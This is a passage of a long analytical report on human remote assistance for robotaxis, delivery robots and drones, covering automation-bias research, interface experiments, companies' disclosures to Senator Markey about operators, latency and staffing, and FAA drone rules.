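
Wing's pilots faced a small version of that problem when, partway through the last task, an experimenter replaced the text of the weather report in a corner of the screen with one showing dangerous conditions. The pilots knew roughly when an update would come and were supposed to pause deliveries. Several took some time to notice, and a few had still not paused the system more than two minutes later. They were trained, busy and expecting the change, so an unexpected failure without an alarm could easily go unnoticed for longer.

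Most of the evidence on boredom comes from military drone simulations. A remote assistant in a large robotaxi fleet may deal with requests throughout a shift and have little time to be bored. Boredom seems more likely in small fleets, at night, or among fleet managers who only watch. The remote-assistance experiments were too short to settle this. Even the DLR sessions lasted only about two and a half hours, including training and questionnaires.

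### Accepting a wrong proposal

Automation bias can cause an operator to miss a problem the machine has not flagged, or to follow wrong advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers have observed both kinds of error in aviation and monitoring tasks. In remote assistance, the operator might fail to notice a stuck vehicle that has sent no alert, or approve a path that leads into a closed lane.

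*Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021) tested how well online participants understood missions in which drones explained their decisions. Participants perceived 62.5 per cent of the mission's status correctly when the drone's decision was correct, but 23 per cent when it was wrong. Five experts also accepted a wrong decision and believed that a person was in the scene when nobody was.

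The paper concludes that explanations made automation bias worse, but these percentages don't establish that, because they compare correct decisions with incorrect ones. To isolate the effect of explanations, researchers would have to show people the same wrong decision with and without one. The results do show that people, including experts, can miss an error even when the decision comes with an explanation.

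*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias among pathologists, cites a meta-analysis in which wrong advice from decision-support software raised the likelihood of an incorrect clinical judgement by 26 per cent. If this increase is relative, a doctor who would be wrong in 10 per cent of cases without advice would be wrong in 12.6 per cent with wrong advice. Evidence is mixed on whether time pressure, inexperience, trust or mental load strengthens the effect.

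People doing their own jobs may also be less susceptible to automation bias than most laboratory participants. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found this bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts on realistic tasks found much weaker bias or none. Remote assistants resemble the experts, since they are trained and their answers have consequences. But the survey attributes the online workers' bias partly to their incentive to finish quickly, and remote assistants have that incentive too if their employer judges them by how quickly they handle requests.

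An error rate for remote assistants cannot be calculated from these figures, because that requires cases in which the machine is known to be wrong. If the software proposes a good path 99 times in 100, an operator who approves every proposal will be right 99 per cent of the time but catch none of the software's errors.

### How the question shapes the answer

A vehicle's status display can influence an operator's judgement even when it contains no direct question. In *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, Bogg and Birrell (2026) examined this in an experiment with three to nine vehicles. Each vehicle's video had a coloured border, a text message explaining any stop, and a timer. When a vehicle had not moved for ten seconds, its border usually turned amber, which participants had learned to interpret as a sign that the stop was probably temporary.

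Participants followed the text messages closely. They intervened 92 per cent of the time when a vehicle requested it and held back 94 per cent of the time when it did not. These results show how much an operator's decision can depend on what the vehicle reports about itself, but they do not prove automation bias, because the messages may usually have been right.

Bogg and Birrell then left out the amber alert in the final event for one vehicle in each trial. Without it, people intervened more often, both when the vehicle needed help and when it did not, although Bogg and Birrell had expected them to miss more vehicles that needed help. The alert had therefore made people more willing to leave a stopped vehicle alone, much as a default answer of "no action needed" would, without making them better at telling the two cases apart.

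The longer a vehicle stood still, the more likely people were to intervene (a correlation of 0.83). Passenger pick-ups and drop-offs, which lasted 45 seconds on average, accounted for more than half of the unnecessary interventions. Participants said they couldn't see whether the passengers were making progress, and some suggested a camera inside the vehicle. A camera seems a better remedy than a reassuring colour, because it would help people tell a slow passenger from a fault.

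Bogg and Birrell recommend that a vehicle send a confirmation when everything is going as expected and no message when it is uncertain. A missing message would prompt the operator to look, which is a sensible default if the connection or the software fails. However, a vehicle that made an error with high confidence would still send the confirmation, which would discourage the operator from checking.

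Direct questions raise similar problems. A yes-or-no question narrows what the operator looks for, and its wording can favour one answer. "Is the van parked?" suggests that it is, whereas "Is the van parked or waiting in traffic?" gives the operator both possibilities. The school bus prompt discussed in the section on incidents was also a narrow question of this kind.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions for labelling data. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions attributed to an AI system when a correction took extra effort. People with a favourable attitude toward AI also corrected fewer errors. This evidence comes from office work, but remote assistance often has the same imbalance, because approving a path takes one click while replacing it means setting several waypoints. A button for "not sure,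 stay stopped" would make withholding approval as easy as giving it.

An operator choosing among several options has to compare them, and all of them may be wrong. Nick and colleagues tested a simple version in which the operator labelled an obstacle as "free", "static object" or "dynamic object". They compared this with drawing a path and setting waypoints in the same six scenes.

| Form of answer | Average time | Workload (1 to 21) |
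|---|---|---|
| Choose a label | 28 s | 5.0 |
| Draw a path | 34 s | 6.9 |
| Set waypoints | 36 s | 6.2 |

The differences in time could be due to chance. According to the paper's abstract, so could the differences in workload, but the detailed results show reliably lower workload for labels than for either alternative. Participants liked waypoints least. As in the DLR experiment, the researchers did not report how often each form of answer led to a wrong decision, which is the comparison a safety manager would most want.

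There is even less evidence on open descriptions. Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021), in *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles*, showed ten people eight driving videos and asked them to describe aloud what was happening and what could happen next. They chose this method because fixed questions limit what people report. It produced a rich set of observations, but it doesn't show whether operators who describe a scene make better decisions than those who answer yes or no. Open descriptions take longer, so they make most sense when the software cannot identify the problem, because any list of options would then be a guess.

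### What might improve judgement

Having operators look at the scene and decide what the taxi should do before they see its proposed path is a promising way to reduce anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first suggestion. None of the remote-assistance experiments above tested this order, and the extra step takes time. In the earlier example of 70 operators who are busy 80 per cent of the time, adding five seconds to each 30-second request would raise that figure to 93 per cent. A company could limit the extra step to requests where a wrong approval might injure someone.

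Inserting deliberately wrong proposals among the real ones would measure how often operators approve bad proposals. Airports already do something similar by inserting images of fake weapons into luggage scans. If an operator rejects 45 of 50 deliberately wrong paths, the estimated catch rate is 90 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 78 to 97 per cent. If the real software proposed a wrong path once in 1,000 requests, the operator would have to answer 50,000 requests, on average, to see 50 real errors. The test might overstate everyday performance, since people who encounter errors more often probably look harder. The company must also make sure that no real vehicle follows a wrong path that an operator approves during a test.

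A second operator helps less if both see the same misleading image. Suppose each operator misses 20 per cent of wrong proposals. If their mistakes are independent, both miss only 4 per cent. But if half of each operator's misses occur because the camera view hides the problem from everyone, both miss about 11 per cent. The company also pays for twice as much operator time and gets more false objections. If each operator independently rejects 5 per cent of good proposals by mistake, nearly 10 per cent will draw an objection from at least one of them. Adding a different camera angle might help more than adding a second operator who sees the same view.

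The vigilance studies Bainbridge cited offer plausible support for breaks and rotation. But they don't show how long a remote assistant can answer requests well, and none of the remote-assistance experiments above varied shift length or the timing of breaks. Rotating people between watching the fleet and answering requests could relieve boredom, but it would also interrupt the fleet manager's awareness of what is happening, so the person taking over would need a proper handover.

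Experiments that tested alerts more directly had mixed results. In another four-hour simulation with unmanned vehicles, participants worked one session with auditory alerts and one without. The results suggested that alerts can help people who are distracted much of the time but may not suit people who can sustain their attention. Wang and colleagues found that people rated their situation awareness higher with vibration, alone or combined with visual information, than with visual information alone, and that vibration did not raise workload.

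Changing the display can also improve performance. In *User-Centered Development and Evaluation of an Adaptive and Modular Human-Machine Interface* (Schrank, 2026), an augmented display that helped operators detect relevant road users significantly reduced collisions and mental workload and improved situation awareness, particularly in poor visibility. Alternative camera perspectives had no major effect. The augmented display is the best-supported of these remedies for remote assistance, because it reduced collisions as well as improving questionnaire results. But the software can highlight only the people it detects, and an operator who gets used to the highlights may pay less attention to a pedestrian without one. A fair test would therefore also include scenes in which the software misses someone.

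## What road fleets disclose about their remote operators

None of these experiments shows how often real vehicles request help, how long they wait for it, or how often an operator's answer is wrong. The companies that run the vehicles could measure all three. On 3 February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey sent seven of them 14 questions about remote operators. Aurora (2026), which develops driverless trucks, and Waymo answered two weeks later. May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla and Zoox answered in March. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey then sent follow-up questions and published the findings in *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

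The letters are the most detailed public account of this work, but they are also advocacy. Policy staff and lawyers signed six of the seven. Miller (2026) reports in *Waymo’s Remote Assistance Isn’t Scandalous* that Markey called Waymo's use of operators in the Philippines "completely unacceptable" at a Senate hearing before the companies replied. An outside auditor has examined Waymo's programme, but the other six companies mention no comparable check.

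Company statements also depend on what each company calls the job. Motional told Markey that it does not use "remote assistance operators" because it calls the work "remote vehicle assistance". In April 2026, the trucking start-up Bot Auto announced a 231-mile delivery with no safety driver, observer or remote operator (Truck News, *Bot Auto completes humanless commercial truckload delivery*). In August, it committed to using remote assistants based in the United States (Guthrie, 2026, *Bot Auto to use U.S.-based remote assistants for its autonomous trucking operations*). Both statements can be true if "remote operator" means a remote driver, but someone who read only the first could easily conclude that nobody was on call.

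### The seven companies compared

The first table covers the operators' powers and what the vehicle does without them.

| Company | Who starts the contact | What operators may do | If the link fails or nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Truck | Give information or advice | Truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as leaving the freeway |
| May Mobility | Not clearly stated | Suggest a driving choice or approve the vehicle's | Not stated |
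| Motional | Vehicle | Approve a plan, suggest a path, direct the vehicle to a safe stop | Vehicle moves to a safe position or stays in one |
| Nuro | Vehicle | Give limited, structured input | Vehicle comes to a safe state |
| Tesla | Vehicle or passenger | Advise, change the path, nudge the vehicle and, as a last resort, drive it | Not stated |
| Waymo | Vehicle | Answer questions and suggest paths; a US team can also prompt a move at 2 mph | Vehicle drives on until it finds a place to pull over |
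| Zoox | Vehicle | Assess the scene, suggest a path | Vehicle can pull over by itself |

The second covers the staff, their connection to the vehicles and the records the companies keep. Most of the latency figures come from the follow-up answers to Markey's office.

| Company | Where operators work | Driving licence | One-way latency | Shift | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Coppell, Texas; Pittsburgh | US | Not disclosed | 12 hours | Recording of each session, linked to the operator |
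| May Mobility | Ann Arbor, Michigan | US | 100–140 ms; 500 ms at worst | 7 h 45 min | Proposals in the vehicle's log; screen recordings |
| Motional | Las Vegas | US, with a few exceptions for disability | 300 ms to the operator, 80 ms back | Not stated | Log of each interaction |
| Nuro | United States | US | 200 ms | Not stated | Detailed logs |
| Tesla | Austin; Palo Alto, California | US, held for at least 3 years | Not disclosed | About 7.5 hours at the desk | Log of all remote actions; weekly audits of some sessions |
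| Waymo | Arizona; Michigan; two cities in the Philippines | US or Philippine | Median of 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad | About 9 hours | Log of every interaction; regular audits |
| Zoox | United States | US | 333 ms at worst | Not stated | Recording and log of all inputs |

The companies and the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey interpret the last column of the first table in opposite ways. The companies present the vehicle's ability to stop when the link fails as proof that it does not need an operator. Markey's office calls it a concession that the vehicle relies on one. Both are partly right, because the vehicle can stop without an operator but may be unable to continue the trip without one, and some stops cause harm.

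### Watching the fleet and moving a stuck vehicle

The companies disclose little about vehicles that need help but don't request it. Waymo writes that its agents do not monitor vehicles with the expectation of spotting trouble. Tesla's operators watch a queue of requests and can connect only when internal software assigns them a vehicle. Motional's *Smart Choices* describes a team that acts when a vehicle stops and does not resume. That might catch a stuck car that had failed to request help, but not one that kept driving down a closed street. May Mobility mentions the rate at which its team "initiates sessions" but does not explain whether an agent can start one without a request. Only Zoox describes its remote staff as monitoring the robotaxis, and even they wait for a request before giving guidance. Other departments may be watching, but by these accounts the industry usually chooses a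 purely reactive design, which misses errors the vehicle's software does not recognize.

Tesla differs most from the others in what operators may do. They can nudge a vehicle a short distance forwards or backwards, unlock its doors, reboot its systems, change its destination and, if everything else has failed, drive it. In its letter to Markey, Tesla says an operator can take control only at 2 mph or less, and can drive at up to 10 mph once the ADS grants access. Elsewhere in the letter, it says the vehicle must start from a standstill, which is slightly stricter. The software also checks the connection and the vehicle's condition before it accepts commands.

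The purpose is sensible, since an operator can move a badly placed car without waiting for a field worker or a firefighter. The speed cap also limits the harm that network delay can do. But Tesla did not disclose its latency or what the car does if the connection drops while an operator is driving, and both matter more for Tesla than for companies whose operators never drive. It also did not report how often operators have taken control. Markey's office considers this omission especially concerning, and that judgment seems right.

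Waymo has a more limited tool for a car that has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a high-speed road. A specially trained member of its Event Response Team, a senior group in the United States, can prompt the car to creep forward at 2 mph with the steering at a fixed angle until it is out of the lane. At that speed, moving 15 metres would take about 17 seconds. Waymo says nobody has used the tool outside training.

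Waymo also says that it has never used remote driving. Under Shi and colleagues' test, this tool would count as remote driving if the command goes straight to the steering and motor, but not if it passes through the car's planning software. In practice the tool closely resembles Tesla's nudge. *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Interaksyon, states that Waymo's staff have never moved a robotaxi on a US road but could do so in rare circumstances. Training matters a great deal for a tool needed this rarely, since an operator may first use it for real on a freeway with traffic approaching from behind.

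### Location, licences and shifts

Waymo is the only one of the seven with operators abroad. About half of its remote assistance agents work in the Philippines through outside vendors, and the rest, including the whole Event Response Team, work in the United States. The overseas agents must hold a Philippine driving licence and pass an English test, and Waymo trains them in local US road rules. They do not handle collisions or other complex emergencies. The arrangement was still in place in August 2026, according to Colorado Politics' *What happens when robotaxis meet motorcades in DC?* (2026).

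Markey's office objects that a foreign licence is no substitute for a US exam, because road rules differ. That is a fair reason not to rely on the licence, but Waymo also requires a certificate for each type of task. A test on roadworks or dark traffic lights is probably a better measure of an assistant's skill than an ordinary driving exam taken years earlier. Motional makes exceptions for staff who cannot get a licence because of a physical disability, which suggests that it too sees the ability to drive as separate from the job. The licence does have the advantage that a public authority sets the exam, whereas Waymo writes and marks its own. Aurora says that requiring a licence also lets it check applicants' driving records.

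Missy Cummings, whose earlier work on drone operators added waiting time to the fan-out formula, told Colorado Politics that people had not thought through the security implications of remote operators watching live footage of Washington. Waymo replied that its car controls itself and can refuse unsafe guidance. This addresses the fear that someone abroad could hijack a car, but not Cummings's concern about what the operators can see.

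Operators' view of the cabin also varies between companies. Motional's agents have no access to cabin cameras or microphones, while some of Waymo's agents check whether a car is occupied or dirty. Motional's rule protects passengers' privacy, but its agents may find it hard to tell whether a delay is due to a slow passenger or a fault, a difficulty that participants in Bogg and Birrell's experiment reported.

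Even when a company's remote operators are all in the United States, they can be far from the vehicles they support. Tesla (2026) told California's utilities regulator that operators in the San Francisco Bay Area provide backup for its service in Austin, about 1,500 miles away.

Aurora's remote operators work 12-hour day or night shifts, three or four days a week. May Mobility's operators work less than eight hours and take a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Neither company can cite strong evidence for its schedule. Aurora's is more worrying because its staff cover nights and its trucks spend much of their time on highways, where requests may be rare and boredom a greater risk. Aurora does let staff take time off for fatigue and promises not to punish them for reporting it.

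Waymo judges its agents by correctness and handling time, while Motional uses completed interactions and the time taken to connect and resolve them. Timing operators is reasonable when vehicles are waiting, but it also rewards quick approval. Waymo counters this by immediately revoking the certification of any agent who makes a mistake and requiring them to retrain. This strongly encourages care, but it may also discourage agents from reporting errors nobody else has noticed. May Mobility turns badly handled sessions into training simulations, counsels the agents individually, and dismisses those who do not improve. All seven companies review at least some sessions, but none published an error rate.

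### Latency is not response time

Public debate has concentrated on latency, the time a signal takes to travel between vehicle and operator, which is only one part of the response time. Markey's original question mixed the two by defining "latency" as the time from a vehicle's request until a human begins to interact, plus the time from the human's input until the vehicle acts on it. Most companies that gave a number gave only the signal's travel time. Waymo explained the difference and added that the whole exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average. No company gave a figure for its average or worst-case response time.

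Even the latency figures are hard to compare. Motional appears slowest from vehicle to operator, at 300 milliseconds, but its return path takes only 80, for a round trip of 380. Nuro's round trip would be longer, at 400, if its 200 milliseconds applies in each direction. Zoox provided only a worst case, and Waymo only a median. The companies also do not say whether their figures include the time to compress and display video.

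Markey's office compares these numbers with research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. That research is the 2019 simulator experiment discussed earlier, in which people steered with a 300-millisecond delay in each direction. The office acknowledges that nobody has identified a dangerous latency for remote assistance, but still treats the differences between companies as a sign of serious risk.

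Waymo wrote that network distance matters much more than physical distance, and pointed out that its US centres are over 1,000 miles apart but have the same latency. Markey's office replied that latency from abroad is two thirds higher. Physical distance accounts for more than half of that 100-millisecond difference, because light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond and so takes at least 55 milliseconds to travel the roughly 11,000 kilometres from San Francisco to Manila. But the difference hardly matters for assistance. If a typical response takes ten seconds, moving every overseas agent to Arizona would save about 0.2 seconds, or 2 per cent, whereas a shortage of free agents could add minutes.

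Zoox and Waymo both argue that latency matters less for them because the vehicle checks any advice against current conditions. That check protects less well against wrong advice about what the scene means, as in a school bus error involving a Waymo car. May Mobility's system also blocks expired commands, but the company does not say how long a command remains valid.

### How many operators for how many vehicles

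Waymo is the only one of the seven to have published its staffing. In February 2026, it had roughly 70 agents on duty at any time to support a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. Waymo had previously kept such numbers confidential, according to the newsletter Understanding AI, quoted in Human Progress' *Waymo reveals key stat*. The newsletter called the number surprisingly small and said it had big implications for Waymo's commercial viability.

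From this figure, Futurism calculated that Waymo had one agent for about every 41 vehicles, counting cars that were charging or parked. Waymo's vehicles drive about 4 million miles a week, or a combined 23,800 miles every hour. If a car in service averages 12 mph including stops, about 2,000 are on the road at a typical moment, or 28 per agent. The number of cars per agent would be higher at busy times unless Waymo puts more agents on duty.

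The figure of 70 counts the agents on duty at one time, not the whole workforce. Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare*, from September 2026, makes the opposite mistake when it states that Waymo employs only 70 agents. Keeping 70 positions filled around the clock takes 11,760 hours of work a week, which at 40 hours each requires about 294 people before holidays and sick leave. The article also used the February number, although the fleet had since grown to over 3,800 vehicles. If 70 were still correct, there would be about 54 vehicles for each agent on duty, but Waymo had told Markey that its staffing would change as its software improved. The earlier ceiling on answered requests also depends on this number, so an up-to-date count would be useful.

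Cruise, the robotaxi company that General Motors owned, disclosed more in 2023 than any of the seven did in 2026. Gizmodo's *Cruise robotaxis require remote human assistance every 4 to 5 miles* (2023) quotes its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, as writing that people were assisting its cars 2 to 4 per cent of the time. A spokesperson added that a session occurred every four to five miles, often because the car had asked for help before it was certain to need it. Cruise also told CNBC that it had one assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars and answered more than 98 per cent of sessions within three seconds, according to Slashdot's *Cruise Confirms Robotaxis Rely On Human Assistance Every Four To Five Miles*.

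These figures are consistent with each other. If each car needs a person 2 to 4 per cent of the time, an assistant with 15 to 20 cars is busy between 30 and 80 per cent of the time. If Cruise's cars also averaged 12 mph, they drove for about 22 minutes between sessions, and each session lasted roughly 27 to 54 seconds, which is close to the handling times in the DLR experiment. The three-second figure covers only how quickly someone picked up the request, and it allows for up to one slower pickup every 200 to 250 miles. It is still more useful than an unspecified number of seconds.

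A much larger staffing figure has caused confusion. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that Cruise had 1.5 workers per vehicle, who intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles (quoted on Nexa, a mailing list in Turin, 2023). The newspaper described a "vast operations staff", so the 1.5 probably included many people who never assisted a car remotely. The figure is a better measure of labour costs than of how well the cars drove.

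At the assumed 12 mph, each Cruise assistant covered 180 to 240 miles of driving per hour on duty. The Waymo figure for February 2026 works out at 340, which is 40 to 90 per cent higher. That is perhaps a smaller improvement than one would expect from the progress in driving software over those years. But Waymo's 70 people include the team that deals with collisions and the police, and the rest may have more idle time than Cruise's staff had. Vogt also wrote that reducing assistance much further would bring no huge cost benefit, so a company may choose to use more assistance than its vehicles need.

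Public evidence on Chinese fleets is thin. Regulators there long required about one remote safety operator for every three vehicles, but have since loosened the rule, according to Human Progress. It attributes the rule to concerns about traffic safety and taxi drivers' jobs, so the ratio is weak evidence of how often the vehicles needed help. The operators' work may also differ. Miller writes that Baidu's Apollo Go and WeRide use operators who can drive the vehicles, and one person can be ready to drive only a few vehicles at once. The difference between one operator per three vehicles in China and one per 28 or 41 at Waymo may therefore reflect different jobs as well as different software.

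Zoox gave no staffing ratio, but it is the only one of the seven companies that described reducing its active fleet when its operators are too busy. Under this policy, its service can grow only as fast as its capacity to help. Zoox did not disclose what workload triggers a reduction, so outsiders cannot tell whether it would happen before queues became long.

### How answers become training data

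The companies expect to need fewer people per vehicle partly because they can train the software on operators' answers. Motional says that when a car is stuck behind another vehicle, an operator draws a path around that vehicle. If the car gets through, the company stores the path with what the car had perceived, including the surrounding road users and the distance the path kept from them. This record can be used to train a neural network to generate paths, with no further labelling. The next time a car gets stuck in a similar place, the network proposes a path and the operator reviews it.

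Motional also uses its operators to test new software. They judge a new model's suggestions before Motional releases the model to the fleet. Failed paths are useful too, as examples of what the car should not do.

This kind of learning has two weaknesses. The company records only scenes in which a car asked for help, so the data cannot correct errors the car makes with confidence. The standard of success is also loose, because a car can cross a closed lane, hit nothing and count as a success. Motional nevertheless writes that it knows with "the utmost confidence" that a path worked once a car has driven it. A second reviewer who did not see the network's proposal could catch some of these false successes, and some hasty approvals, before they become training examples, though at some expense.

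According to Motional, unusual static obstacles made up about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6 per cent by March 2026. It credits better lane changing and other avoidance skills. Motional did not publish the total number of interactions, so these shares do not show whether operators are called in less often. Suppose there were 100 interactions in 2022, of which 90 concerned static obstacles. If the other ten had stayed the same, static obstacles would now cause fewer than one, and the total would have fallen by almost 90 per cent. If the total had stayed at 100, the other kinds would have grown from 10 to 94. In both cases the operators' work has moved away from parked vehicles and debris to other situations, much as Bainbridge would have predicted.

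None of the seven companies describes software that answers requests in place of a person, but automation is taking over other parts of the work. Waymo's cars already resolve most of their requests themselves, and Waymo says the number of requests per mile has fallen materially. In Motional's control room, an algorithm can rank requests by weighing safety, whether there is a passenger, and how long the car has been stuck.

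The operator's part has also shrunk. In *Smart Choices*, a Motional product manager describes a car that generates several solutions and has a person confirm one. This makes each answer faster, but the operator now approves a route instead of working one out. The article gives the rule against crossing a lane divider as an example of one that makes a car stop and request help, but it also says the car will not accept a suggestion that breaks driving rules. Presumably an operator can override some rules but not others. Knowing which rules can be overridden would reveal a good deal about how much protection the car's own check provides.

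### The refusal to publish request rates

Markey asked each company how often its vehicles use remote assistance and how often the operator's answer changes the vehicle's plan. All seven declined to give a rate. Waymo and May Mobility called the information confidential. Nuro warned that disclosing operational details could create security vulnerabilities, and Aurora offered a private briefing. Tesla left the question out of its reply and wrote that answering some of the questions would expose trade secrets.

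Waymo makes the fullest trade-secret argument. It believes the data would show competitors how its engineering is progressing and how it plans to expand. This is plausible for a breakdown by city and hour, which together with staffing figures would show where the service is expensive to run. The argument is much weaker for a single national rate of help requests, which would not show a rival how to achieve the same rate. Cruise published such a rate in 2023, and Waymo itself released its agent count after years of secrecy.

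May Mobility argues, correctly, that the numbers are not comparable because no standard defines them. Suppose a fleet's vehicles make 1,000 requests and resolve 900 by themselves. Of the 100 that people answer, 60 concern a dirty seat or an empty cabin, 30 confirm what the vehicle would have done anyway, and 10 change its path. One company could honestly report 1,000 requests and another 10. This is a reason to agree on a definition, but it doesn't justify keeping the numbers secret. Companies that share a standard definition of remote assistance could presumably agree on how to count it.

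A better argument against publishing a raw request rate is that if the public treats every request as a failure, companies will want their vehicles to make fewer requests. The quickest way to do this is to raise the threshold for requesting help, which improves the published number but leaves more uncertain decisions to the software. Waymo comes close to making this argument when it calls requests a "helpful safety redundancy". To counter this incentive, a request rate would need to appear beside measures that get worse when vehicles request help too rarely, such as long stops and traffic violations.

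People can trust the technology and still want companies to publish this information. Miller considers remote assistance normal and desirable, like a taxi driver radioing the dispatcher, but still faults the industry for preferring not to draw attention to it. Markey's office argues that companies making bold claims about safety and autonomy owe the public the information needed to judge those claims. That seems right about autonomy. A vehicle that needs advice every five miles may be safe, but its safety record is then partly due to the people advising it.

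California has already tried a common definition for a related measure. In November 2024, the state's utilities regulator began requiring companies to report when their vehicles get stuck, partly to inform the public (CPUC, 2024). A vehicle counts as stuck if it stops for at least 120 seconds and cannot proceed without outside help. Such stops are hard to count even with a definition. Waymo objects that only an expert reviewing each stop could establish whether the vehicle really needed help.

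After the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, Waymo's lawyer declined to tell a conference with the regulator on 9 January how many vehicles had stalled. He cited trade secrets, and some of the audience laughed sceptically, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later Waymo disclosed 1,593 such stops, some of them due to ordinary traffic, but said it was not giving up its claim to confidentiality in other cases. The disclosure makes it harder to argue that such a total is a valuable secret.

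The city needed more detail than the total. In *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), the agency explains that it cannot see the detailed reports Waymo files with the state, because Waymo claims confidential treatment for them. Emergency planners want to know how long each stop lasted and whether it was near a fire station, a hospital or a transit line. They have a stronger claim to this information than a competitor or even a senator, because the stops happen on streets the city has to keep open.

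In the same proceeding, Waymo opposed a requirement to report how long passengers wait for customer support, arguing that there was no sign of unreasonably long waits in general. People outside the company cannot easily confirm this without the data. US companies already have to file crash reports, but these do not cover a car that blocks a street for twenty minutes while waiting for an operator and hits nothing.

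## Operating experience with drones, ships and delivery robots

How long a machine can safely wait for help determines how quickly an operator must answer, and so how many machines that operator can look after. A robotaxi can stand still while it waits, though it may block a street. A delivery robot may be halfway across a road when it needs help, a drone has to stay in the air, and a loaded ship keeps moving for minutes after its engine stops.

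### Delivery robots in Seoul

*A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone* (Rojas, December 2026) describes a pavement robot in Seoul. According to the full headline, remote staff "still steer it through every crosswalk, jam and stuck wheel". The 99.2 percent figure comes from a company announcement, not a study, and was covered in The Korea Times' *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help* (2026). The company, Woowa Brothers, runs the Korean delivery app Baemin and has used robots to deliver groceries in the Gangnam district since February 2025.

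The newspaper's headline refers to journeys, but its article says that the robots covered 99.2 per cent of their travel distance without human intervention. The same confusion occurred in August, when The Korea Times' *Woowa Brothers unveils smarter, faster delivery robot* (2026) said that 99 per cent of the robot's "services" ran without intervention, while Asia Today's *배민, 배달 로봇 딜리 신모델 B마트 배달 현장 투입* gave the figure as a share of distance. If 99.2 per cent of journeys needed no help, operators would step in on one trip in 125, but if the figure is a share of distance, they could step in on every trip.

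To convert one into the other, let *s* be the share of distance without help, *D* the distance per delivery including the return, and *m* the average distance a robot covers during one intervention. The number of interventions per trip is then

*n* = (1 − *s*) × *D*/*m*

Woowa Brothers has not published *D* or *m*. The robots deliver up to about 2.5 km from the store, so suppose an average round trip is 3 km. At 99.2 per cent autonomy, people help with 0.008 × 3,000 = 24 metres of each trip. The last column of the table uses two of the company's other figures, 7,000 km of autonomous driving a month and 14 hours of service a day, and assumes that the robots run every day.

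| Distance covered per intervention | Interventions per trip | Interventions per hour, whole fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 4.8 | 27 |
| 24 m | 1 | 5.6 |
| 100 m | 0.24 | 1.3 |

Five metres is enough to get around a badly parked scooter. One operator could serve the whole fleet even at nearly five interventions a trip. If each intervention took 43 seconds, the average in the DLR experiment with a simulated shuttle, 27 interventions an hour would take up about a third of the operator's time.

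The formula also leaves out help that doesn't involve driving the robot. If an operator confirms that a crossing is clear and the robot then drives across by itself, the whole crossing counts as autonomous. The claim that operators steer the robots through every crosswalk is doubtful. Kim (2026) ordered a delivery and reported in *9차선 건넌 배달로봇, 현관 문턱은 못 넘었다* that the robot can cross a nine-lane road. Such a road is about 30 metres wide, so even one remotely driven crossing would exceed the 24 metres. Operators may approve many crossings, but they can't be driving the robots over all of them if wide roads are common on the routes.

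Woowa Brothers also says that interventions per delivery have fallen to about an eighth of their initial level, without giving that level. Monthly distance has grown 125-fold, from 56 km, and distance per order has risen by 17 per cent, so the fleet makes roughly 107 times as many deliveries. If the 56 km covers a full month, operators would intervene about 13 times as often in total as they did at launch.

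One operator can now oversee more than 20 robots, up from two or three. The Korea Times attributes this to a new monitoring system, which gives operators a task only when a robot needs help. Previously, they watched every robot continuously. The change may also explain some of the fall in interventions, since people who watched only three vehicles in Bogg and Birrell's experiment tended to micromanage them. However, it removes the chance that an operator will notice a robot that has made a mistake but hasn't requested help.

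The ratio overstates how many robots are under way at once. The fleet covers about 17 km in total during each hour of service. If a robot averages 3.6 km/h including stops, only about five are under way at a typical moment, and the rest are parked, charging or loading.

People other than remote operators also help delivery robots. *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (Cheon and Shin, 2026) draws on fieldwork in two Seoul districts and finds that each successful delivery relies on human labour around the robot. Rojas cites research on online videos in which seven pedestrians pushed a stuck robot. Such help is free for the company and probably isn't included in intervention counts.

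### How one pilot came to supervise many drones

US rules still require a drone to remain visible to people on the ground, with limited exceptions, according to FLYING's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal* (BVLOS means "beyond visual line of sight"). A pilot who has to keep each drone in sight cannot supervise dozens of them across a city.

Delivery companies got exemptions from the line-of-sight rule. The *Drone Normalization Strategy Report Update 2026* (2026) from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, lists the first drone exemptions in 2014 and exemptions for flight beyond visual line of sight in 2023. The FAA has also certified seven drone operators as air carriers. Once nobody had to see the aircraft, the pilot's workload became the limit on fleet size. Software flies the planned route, and the pilot deals with exceptions such as bad weather or a nearby helicopter.

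The FAA grants these permissions case by case, so no single approved ratio of drones to pilots applies to the whole industry. The simulator study of Wing's staff tested 30 and 76 drones per pilot, but those numbers do not show what the FAA would allow over a city.

In August 2025, the FAA proposed a general rule, Part 108, to replace the case-by-case system. It would allow routine flights beyond visual line of sight under common standards. Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Proposed Rule May Open American Skies to Expanded Commercial Drone Deployments* describes automated data services that would keep the drones' planned routes apart and check that each drone follows its route. Without these services, pilots in the control room would have to do this work.

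The most disputed provision would give a drone priority over a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position (Crowell & Moring, *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule*, 2026). The drone would not have priority in busy controlled airspace, during take-offs and landings at airports and heliports, or in the most densely populated areas. Many commenters objected that rules that vary by place would confuse pilots.

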